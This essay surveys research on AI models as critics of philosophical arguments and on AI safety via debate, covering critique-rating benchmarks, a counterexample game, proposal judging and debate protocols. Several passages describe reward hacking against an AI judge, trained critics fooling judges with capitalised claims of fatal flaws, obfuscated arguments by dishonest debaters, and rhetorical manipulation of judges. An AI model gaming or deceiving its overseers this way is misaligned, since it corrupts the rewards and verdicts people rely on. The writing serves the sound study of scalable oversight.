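A critic is a model that looks for flaws in an argument or judges the flaws that others allege. If models were good critics, a reader who suspected that an AI's treatise was false but couldn't say why could ask another AI to find the mistake. Criticism also gives researchers something narrower to test than philosophical ability as a whole, because philosophers who disagree about which philosophy to teach an AI may still agree that a particular objection is bad.

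### Grading objections instead of conclusions

Nobody can grade a model's answer to whether utilitarianism is true, so Cooper and colleagues had models judge arguments about such questions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that it seems wrong to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Or he could object that utilitarianism gives no clear advice in a universe with infinitely many people, where total well-being may be infinite whatever anyone does.

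A utilitarian and an opponent could agree that both objections are reasonable, that the trolley case is more central to the theory, and that the problem of infinity depends less on intuition. They could also agree that the problem of infinity hardly matters if Alice has said she is only discussing finite populations. Few of the great debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, so textbooks can teach those arguments.

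The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 texts that each defend a position in ethics, decision theory, politics or a similar subject. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. All ratings run from 0 to 1. "Centrality" is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and "strength" is how far the critique shows that they are false. "Correctness" is the share of the critique's own statements that are true. The raters also scored clarity, padding, overall quality and whether the critique kept to a single issue.

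Multiplying strength by centrality gives the fraction of the position that a critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance. If X were false, that would fall to 50%, which is a third lower, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 1/2, and it refutes

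1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

of the position. A critique with one fatal objection and nine mistaken ones can still get full marks for strength, though not for correctness. This is reasonable, because one sound objection is enough to defeat an argument, but somebody still has to work out which of the ten it is.

To find out how far people agree about such ratings, four of the raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and the other two scored some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. The rule was to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters came to agree closely on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion.

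Three disagreements remained large. One was about a text claiming that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. Three raters scored the critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Cooper scored it 0.35. They disagreed about how compelling the example was, and further discussion could not settle that.

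The raters also had to decide how much of the wider debate to consider. One text argued that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique replied that an act is bad only if it is bad for a particular person, and that the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers have raised serious problems for this view, though many people find it convincing at first. A rater who considers only the critique will score it higher than one who also considers the replies to it. Dai's tree of arguments causes the same difficulty on a larger scale.

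So people can often agree about an objection, at least after a long discussion, without agreeing about the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. A group that included followers of Derrida would be a harder test.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One example from the dataset shows how a critic can go wrong. The philosopher David Hume is usually credited with the idea that no description of how things are can by itself imply how anyone ought to act. One text claims to refute this with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. In slightly simplified form, it is:

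Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the text, both premises are purely descriptive, since one is about what a person believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

Cooper and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to rate a critique claiming that the argument is illegitimate because its first premise already contains the word "ought". The model gave the critique 0.9 overall and called it excellent, but three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

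The experts rejected it because the premise only reports a belief. Someone who says that Aunt Dahlia believes in ghosts isn't claiming that ghosts exist. In the same way, a person who thinks that nobody has any moral duties can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one.

A better critique targets the premise that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. For the argument to work, this premise must imply that if she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Someone who denies all moral duties would have to reject that claim on learning what Aunt Dahlia believes about Bertie. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

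Opus 4 nearly identified the problem. Its explanation noted that the premise "describes a belief" and is grammatically descriptive, but concluded that the belief contains hidden moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. The model did not check whether someone could accept the premise without accepting any moral claim. Such arguments often have an "ought" hidden in a premise, so the model may have recognised the pattern without checking where the "ought" was. Some models in *Humanity's First Exam* made a similar mistake by solving the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed.

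Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict with little reasoning. They found that methods such as adding worked examples to the instructions could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

A reader who relied on Opus 4 would have been right to doubt the argument, but for the wrong reason. Someone defending the argument could then easily show that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief is only a report, and anyone listening might conclude that the argument has survived criticism.

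### How the models scored

Cooper and colleagues tested how well models could rank critiques of the same text by quality. A model gets no penalty for ranking two critiques in the same order as Cooper, but if it reverses them, the penalty is the difference between her ratings. Ranking a critique she rated 0.2 above one she rated 0.9 therefore adds a penalty of 0.7, while ranking a 0.43 above a 0.45 adds only 0.02. The model's error is the average penalty.

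GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get half of the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got about 23% wrong, if larger differences count for more. On the 52 critiques that the group discussed, the human raters' initial ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the group's final average, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. However, GPT-5's margin of error was very wide, and the comparison favors the humans because their own ratings went into the average.

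More capable models generally did better, but extra "thinking", in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small enough to be chance. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

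If so, it is some evidence for Dai's side of his debate with Shulman about whether skill in checkable subjects carries over to philosophy. But the overall ranking is evidence for Shulman's side, because the models that were best at other tasks were mostly best at this one too.

The scores may also be too high or too low as a measure of philosophical judgement. Long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, and critiques by models were more often weak, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising who wrote each critique. But the researchers also deliberately added critiques on which the best models disagreed, which made the test harder.

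All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged version of the dataset, called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score on LMCA is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Experts don't agree perfectly, so the highest score anyone could expect is about 85.

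LMCA makes up 60% of the index. The rest is split equally between a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a test of decision theory, the study of rational choice. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling within about a year.

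Models had already come close to a perfect score on a test of decision theory. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of its 407 multiple-choice questions, which cover situations such as one where somebody has reliably predicted the model's choice. These questions can be very confusing, but experts can work out the answer to each. Models were further from a perfect score when judging the quality of informal objections.

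### Definitions and counterexamples

A critic also has to come up with objections. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested this with a game that philosophy students sometimes play. One player defines a word, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and then they repair the definition and repeat. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then had to produce a counterexample, and another had to repair the definition.

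Some of the counterexamples were good. Given the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, Claude Opus 4.5 described a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun. Everyone agreed that poker is still a game. In another round, the definition required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and the model described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. All the judges rejected this counterexample, because two miles can be close in the countryside.

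Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 of the model's counterexamples from the early rounds. They accepted 32% on average. When Opus 4.5 judged the same counterexamples, it accepted 60%. Each of the five people judged all 60, which makes 300 human verdicts, and the paper's figures imply that they compare with the model's verdicts as follows:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
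|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

People agreed with Opus 4.5 on 90% of the counterexamples it rejected, but on only 47% of those it accepted. A reader could therefore trust the model to throw out bad counterexamples, but would have to check the ones it kept.

The people also often disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, and Opus 4.5 agreed with the majority on 68%, so its agreement rate was not unusual. But its disagreements were nearly all in one direction. It was also judging counterexamples written by another copy of itself, which may have made it more generous.

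It isn't always clear that the people were right. One counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this is not a game, but Opus 4.5 said it is, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Cooper and colleagues would give no credit for the appeal to experts, but the point about usage is fair, since people do talk about games of make-believe. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no one feature is common to all games, so there may be no correct verdict.

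Drucker and Mahowald also ran the game for 50 rounds with a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had Opus 4.5 judge the results. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. Opus 4.5 accepts about twice as many counterexamples as people do, so people would probably have accepted even fewer of the late ones.

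The definitions were not getting more accurate as valid counterexamples became rarer, although a perfect definition would have none. The instructions required a counterexample in every round, so a model that could not find a valid one was likely to produce an invalid one. Another model would then repair a fault that did not exist, often by adding an exception. The definitions turned into lists of special cases, much like a theory whose defenders add assumptions only to protect it.

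Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In ten-round games that Opus 4.5 played against itself, the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared or disappeared about four times per game. Showing the models all the earlier definitions and counterexamples did not help.

Nobody has tested people over 50 rounds under the same conditions as the models. Drucker and Mahowald note that human philosophers improve their definitions over long periods. This is true for some concepts, but definitions of knowledge also grew longer and more complicated after Gettier's counterexamples, and philosophers still haven't agreed on one. When the models add long lists of exceptions, they may be failing in the same way people do, only much faster.

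### Choosing between research proposals

Judging research into AI safety has more consequences than judging a definition of "sandwich", and some of that research is conceptual too. For example, to find out whether a model is deceptive, researchers have to decide what it believes and intends.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise good proposals for such research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the scores differ by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly about their judgements, so these should be fairly clear cases.

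Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. Because there are so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and most other models did not do clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it and too little to whether the proposal was a good idea.

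Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently, and Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. These results suggest that general progress in AI has not brought much progress in this kind of judgement, but the evidence is weak because there were so few pairs.

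An online commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. This is a good reason not to treat 60% as the limit of what the model can do. It also makes the human choices a less reliable standard, because a researcher who studied a proposal for a day might change their mind.

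Models do much better when an experiment can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave each model a fixed research problem and a limited amount of computing. The model designed experiments, another AI ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human experts and was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Both tests are about research judgement, but in *TasteVal* a bad idea soon leads to a bad result and the model can drop it, while a critic of a philosophical argument has no experimental results to go on.

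Most open-ended work is somewhere in between. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

### How useful an unreliable critic can be

In these tests, AI critics found many simple flaws but also reported many that weren't there. They could still be useful to a reader who knows this. Suppose somebody asks a model like Opus 4.5 for 100 objections to an AI's treatise, and the model does as well as it did in the early rounds of the counterexample game. About 32 of the objections will be sound by human standards. If the model then discards the ones it rejects on a second look, 60 will remain, of which 28 are sound. The reader misses four good objections but doesn't have to read 36 bad ones.

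If the treatise's author has already answered the obvious objections and repaired the text many times, the late rounds of the game are a better guide. At most nine of the 100 objections might then be sound, and perhaps only five by human standards. These figures come from different models and from definitions of single words, so the true numbers for a treatise could be very different. But critics are likely to do worse as the simple flaws disappear, and a false philosophy that has survived for a long time has probably already lost them.

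The most obvious harm of a false objection is the time a reader spends checking it before discarding it. False objections can also make a philosophy look stronger. Polanyi observed that a system of belief gains strength when its defenders defeat objections one by one. If an AI correctly answers 95 bad objections in public, its philosophy will seem to have passed 95 tests, although none of them could have exposed a flaw.

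The way models write adds to the problem. Drucker and Mahowald found that Opus 4.5 almost always quoted exact clauses of a definition and suggested improvements, while people more often gave a short verdict such as "seems totally fine". The model's judgements look more careful, but in the Aunt Dahlia case it gave a detailed, confident explanation for the wrong answer. Readers without the expertise to check such an explanation may find it hard to resist. Having another AI argue the opposite side before a judge might help.

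Experts may need help from AI models the least. Before one of the group discussions, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings while consulting the best models' judgements. She improved her ratings considerably, but she thought most of the benefit came from considering the critiques a second time and little came from the models. This is one person's impression of models from 2025. Current models score higher, and someone less experienced than Cooper would probably gain more from them.

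### When the experts share the mistake

Almost all of these scores measure how closely models agree with experts. Agreement is a sensible test of whether a model can spot flaws that experts see, but it cannot show whether the model can spot flaws they have missed.

Suppose a text assumes that only creatures with language can have interests, and the experts believe this too. A critique points out that a dog with a burned paw howls and avoids the stove for weeks. The experts consider this naive and rate it 0.1. A model scored on agreement with the experts would get full marks for rating it 0.1 and lose points for rating it 0.9, even though the higher rating is right. If developers then used the experts' ratings for training, they would teach the better critic to agree with the mistake. The same thing could happen at the lowest level of a hierarchy of AI graders.

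When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the human solutions to some physics problems, people could repeat the calculations and discover that the model was right. With a philosophical critique, they can only ask more experts. Discussion does not necessarily help either. In TASTE, discussing the judgements and leaving out the less confident ones raised agreement among the researchers from 53% to 68%. Discussion can increase agreement because people notice that they misread something, but also because a persuasive person convinces a colleague of something false.

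The standard is sometimes one person's opinion, as in the 2025 ranking, which compared models only with Cooper's ratings. In the case of the two people without legs, she disagreed with her colleagues, so a model that shared the majority's view of that critique could have lost points.

Even the Aunt Dahlia example is open to doubt. A defender of the argument could say that "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" is not a moral claim by itself, because it would imply nothing about anyone's duties if she only had beliefs about horses and cooking. On this view, it implies something about duty only when combined with the premise about Bertie. Philosophers have argued about how to classify statements like this since Arthur Prior raised the problem in 1960. The experts gave the better critique full marks for strength, meaning that it completely refutes what it attacks. They may be right, but a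 model that rated its strength at 0.7 because of this reply would have been reasoning well and would have received a worse score.

The choice of texts in the 2025 dataset also limits what it can show about new kinds of error. The texts come mostly from books, magazines, blogs and students' essays, and only 68 were written mainly by models, so most of the mistakes in them are ones that people make. A model could match the experts perfectly and still have had hardly any practice at finding mistakes peculiar to AI. It might not find them easily, since a critic of the treaty adviser would have to think of schmonesty before it could object to it. The proposals in TASTE came from a model, but researchers decided which ones were better, so a flaw that no person could see had no effect on the scores.

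The consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody has to know the right answer. The researchers might ask one copy of a model how likely it is that fish have interests, and another copy how likely it is that fish have interests and that people should stop catching them. If the answers are 30% and 40%, they are inconsistent, because two claims together can't be more likely than either one alone. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below perfect, so this method can expose some errors that experts share with the models.

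An inconsistency shows that there is a mistake but not where it is, as with Kant's pair of arguments about the beginning of the world. The method also finds fewer mistakes as models become more consistent. A model that consistently answered as if only creatures with language have interests would get a perfect score, even if that view were false.

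## Whether debate between AIs exposes a false argument

A critic's list of objections leaves the reader to work out which are sound. In a debate, a second AI answers the objections, and the two keep arguing until someone less able than either can see who is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that understand more than their supervisors do.

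In a debate, two AIs receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides who won. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Debate is proposed mainly as a training method. Developers would reward the winner so that the model learns to give answers it can defend against an equally able opponent. After training, users would normally see only the answer.

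### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

Suppose two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may show the judge a single pixel. One says truthfully that the photograph shows a cat, and that a certain small spot is the cat's green eye. The other has claimed it shows a dog, so he says the spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Each answer commits the liar to further claims that must all fit the real photograph, while the honest debater needs only one that doesn't. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, and she reveals it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say only experiments can show where this holds.

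The same method can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. There are 172 prime numbers below 1,024. Suppose a debater says there are 173, and her opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. The lower half contains 97, so if she gives that number correctly, she has to claim 76 for the upper half, which contains 75. He disputes the upper half, she divides it again, and after ten divisions they are arguing about one number. If she ends up claiming that 1,001 is prime, the judge can multiply 7 by 11 by 13 and see that it isn't. A range of about a million numbers would take only twenty divisions.

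Dai's tree of arguments soon becomes too large to read, but a debate follows only one path through it, so after ten rounds the judge has read about ten statements. If both debaters always choose their best reply, the outcome of that path shows which side the whole tree supports. Irving and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this, in which perfect debaters enable a judge who can only make quick checks to answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in long board games.

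The assumption that debaters are perfect is demanding. In the dispute about primes, the opponent has to know at every division which half contains the mistake.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions under rules like these. They fixed several weaknesses. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, which is the "motte and bailey" again. Their remedy was to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't choose its answer according to what would now be useful.

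They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Take a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Both debaters know that one is false, but neither knows which, because finding out would mean factoring the number.

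If the honest debater has to name the bad step, he will succeed by luck once in 100 tries. The judge can't do much better by spot checks. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that a 100-step argument has one flaw or none, and finds nothing wrong in ten steps chosen at random. The probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

It is also easy to overestimate an argument whose steps all look good. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is

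0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To be about 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be 99.9% sure of each step. Hardly anyone can judge a claim about physics that precisely, let alone one about ethics.

The ranges of factors look suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for arguments that don't. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false. For example, if F is "only creatures with language have interests", A might be "pain requires concepts". The debater can split each statement in two the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, only one of them false, so each has a 99.2% chance of being true. The debater doesn't need to know which one is false, so an AI that sincerely believed F could build the same argument by accident.

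An honest debater may well sense that something is wrong with such an argument. But a physicist's intuition, for example, often comes from solving many problems, and a judge who hasn't solved them can't check it. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson step by step. True conclusions can also need long arguments in which every step matters, and these look much the same to the judge as false arguments.

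### Doubting every step a little

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is, but doesn't have to identify which is false. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. If the prover was right about the direction, it earns a reward in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. If it was wrong, it is penalized.

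Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims of ten steps each, and one of the hundred steps is bad. The estimator says the conclusion is false and gives each subclaim a 10% chance of containing the bad step. The prover picks a subclaim and says this estimate is too pessimistic, which is probably correct. The prover then has to set out the ten steps of that subclaim, and the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being faulty. When a person checks one step and finds it sound, the estimator was wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

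This means the debate allows Moore's reply to the sceptic, because the estimator can reject a long argument by doubting every premise slightly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the procedure. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average winnings low while using only moderately more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is "stable". Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion that rests on them has at most a chance of

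ρ · ε

of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. For an argument with two levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ³, which is 1/64 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller this reward is, the more computation the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover's winnings below it.

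The procedure therefore favours conclusions with many separate supports over those that depend on a long chain of argument. It rejects a true conclusion when the only arguments for it are unstable. That is a safer mistake than accepting a false conclusion, but a surprising truth in philosophy may well depend on a long chain.

The proof is itself a small example of the problem it addresses, because its first version, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are listed as additional authors on the July 2026 version. Guan and Hou have since tried the procedure with trained language models. In *When Debate Fails*, they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

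### What the experiments found

Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges had not read, and this made the judges more accurate. Earlier debates of one or two turns had made no significant difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were more accurate after the models had practised debating against themselves. Other work from 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but didn't consistently help when nothing was hidden. Philosophy is closer to the second case, because the reader usually has the whole argument and still can't tell whether it is right.

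Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after two copies of GPT-4o argued about them. Half of the judges accepted mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and either people or weaker models as judges. The share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

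| Experiment | Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human judges improved in both studies. When they instead heard from a single AI adviser who argued for a right or wrong answer at random, their accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0% in the first study and from 51.3% to 48.8% in the second. So the improvement came from having an opponent, not from extra information alone. But in the second study, the judges' 16-point gain started from below the 50% expected from guessing, because about half of them held a false general belief about the technology. With only about 90 judges in that test, their final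 accuracy of 57.6% may be little better than guessing. Among the models, the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the much larger drop for Gemma could not.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model, the proposer, offered a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five pairings, the judge was about 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than when it heard only the proposer. In the other two, the difference was about one point or less. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's objection without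 testing it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that added mathematics, suggests that even successful judges may mostly have been deferring to the critic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, although the critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. Irving and colleagues described debate as powerful in theory because the back-and-forth narrows the dispute, but these gains seem to come from having a good critic and little from that process.

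Rhetorical manipulation can also sway people who judge a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AIs. In some debates, one side used more jargon, more words, a fallacy, or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so those in ordinary debates may be weaker. Still, the shift is slightly larger than the 6.9 points that debate added in the COVID-19 study.

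All of these experiments used debate to help a judge with a particular question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the original idea of using debate for training. (RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking is learning to fool that judge.) A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model decided whether to reward each solution. Without a critic, the first model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic.

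The critic learned to fool the judge too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same work, describes critics that wrote in capitals and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Training only worked when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. That is enough to point out a wrong sign in an equation, but an objection to a moral theory may need more.

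### When the last claim is an intuition

In all of these experiments, the correct answers were known. In philosophy, a debate can narrow a dispute perfectly without settling it. Suppose two AIs debate whether only creatures with language have interests, and one brings up the dog with the burned paw. After a few rounds they agree about the dog's nerves, behaviour and evolution, and disagree only about whether a creature that can't describe its pain has any interest in the pain stopping. This disagreement is as narrow as the claim about a pixel, but the judge can't check it as they could check a pixel, and still has the same intuition about it as before the debate.

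Irving and colleagues thought it easy to believe that debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, since judges may cling to mistaken moral feelings. There is some evidence that AI judges cling to their beliefs in this way. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a technology, its accuracy on related claims fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%, so in both cases debate moved the judge further towards what it already believed. People were more flexible in the COVID-19 study, where sceptical judges improved from 62% to 69%, but their debaters could cite published research. That result may not carry over to moral questions, because no study has measured, for example, whether a dog has an interest.

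The proofs about prover-estimator debate don't help with this, because they treat the human verdict in the last round as correct by definition. They show that the AIs will learn to give the answer that people's judgements of small claims support. That is close to what people want if Carlsmith is right that much of ethics consists of extending human practice in a human way, but it may not be if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. In 1785, for example, a debate about Bentham's essay could have narrowed to whether an act that harms nobody can still be wicked. Most judges would have said yes, and Bentham's side would have lost however well it argued.

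Self-protecting systems cause a different problem. A reader of *Debate update* objected that most bad arguments in real life rest on a set of wrong beliefs, each of which explains away the objections to the others, rather than on one isolated flaw. Debate in its original form follows only one objection at a time, so a defender of the poison oracle could blame a single bad batch and win. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are of each point, which would let an opponent multiply the probabilities of all the excuses. Multiplying would work against the oracle, but not against the AI that blames every objection on projection, because it needs only one excuse.

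### A premise that both debaters accept

The debaters in these experiments were usually copies of one model, so they had the same beliefs. The original rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so if both think that only creatures with language have interests, they will agree at once and the judge will hear no debate.

Developers can avoid this by requiring one debater to oppose whatever the other says. The opponent then has a reason to attack even a premise it accepts, if it expects the judge to doubt that premise. This could expose some mistakes that neither debater would have noticed by reflection. For example, the AI adviser that follows schmonesty leaves a minister with the false belief that a treaty is easy to cancel. Its opponent may have the same concept and consider the advice honest, but to win the debate it could still propose asking the minister how hard the treaty is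 to cancel. The judge could then compare the minister's answer with the text of the treaty, without needing to understand how the adviser chose its words.

The premise about language has no such test. An opponent could still attack it, perhaps with the example of the dog, but a critic that must always object will also object to true premises. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment reportedly claimed with great confidence to have found fatal flaws, and in mathematics the researchers could check those claims against the right answers. A judge of a philosophical debate learns something from an objection only if the critic would have found it harder to make an equally good one against a true premise. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future experiments on questions without clear answers could use a more powerful model's answers in place of known correct ones. Such experiments would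 show whether debate leads a weak judge to agree with the stronger model, but that model may share the debaters' false belief.

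## Whether different AIs share the same blind spots

Two copies of one model share their false beliefs, so a debate between them can leave a false premise unchallenged. Asking a different model, ideally one from another developer, helps only if that model makes mistakes on different questions. If it makes the same mistakes, it will approve them, and the reader will become more confident without being better informed.

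### How often two models accept the same falsehood

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it a false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both models accept is

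p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two AIs have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of claims. Any overlap beyond that comes from their tendency to fail on the same claims.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept only 0.5%, so their disagreements expose 90% of the better model's mistakes. If the weaker model shares all of the better one's mistakes, they both accept 5%, and comparing them exposes none of those mistakes. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates. Even at a correlation of 0.3, they both accept about 2.5% of false claims, which leaves half of the better model's mistakes undetected.

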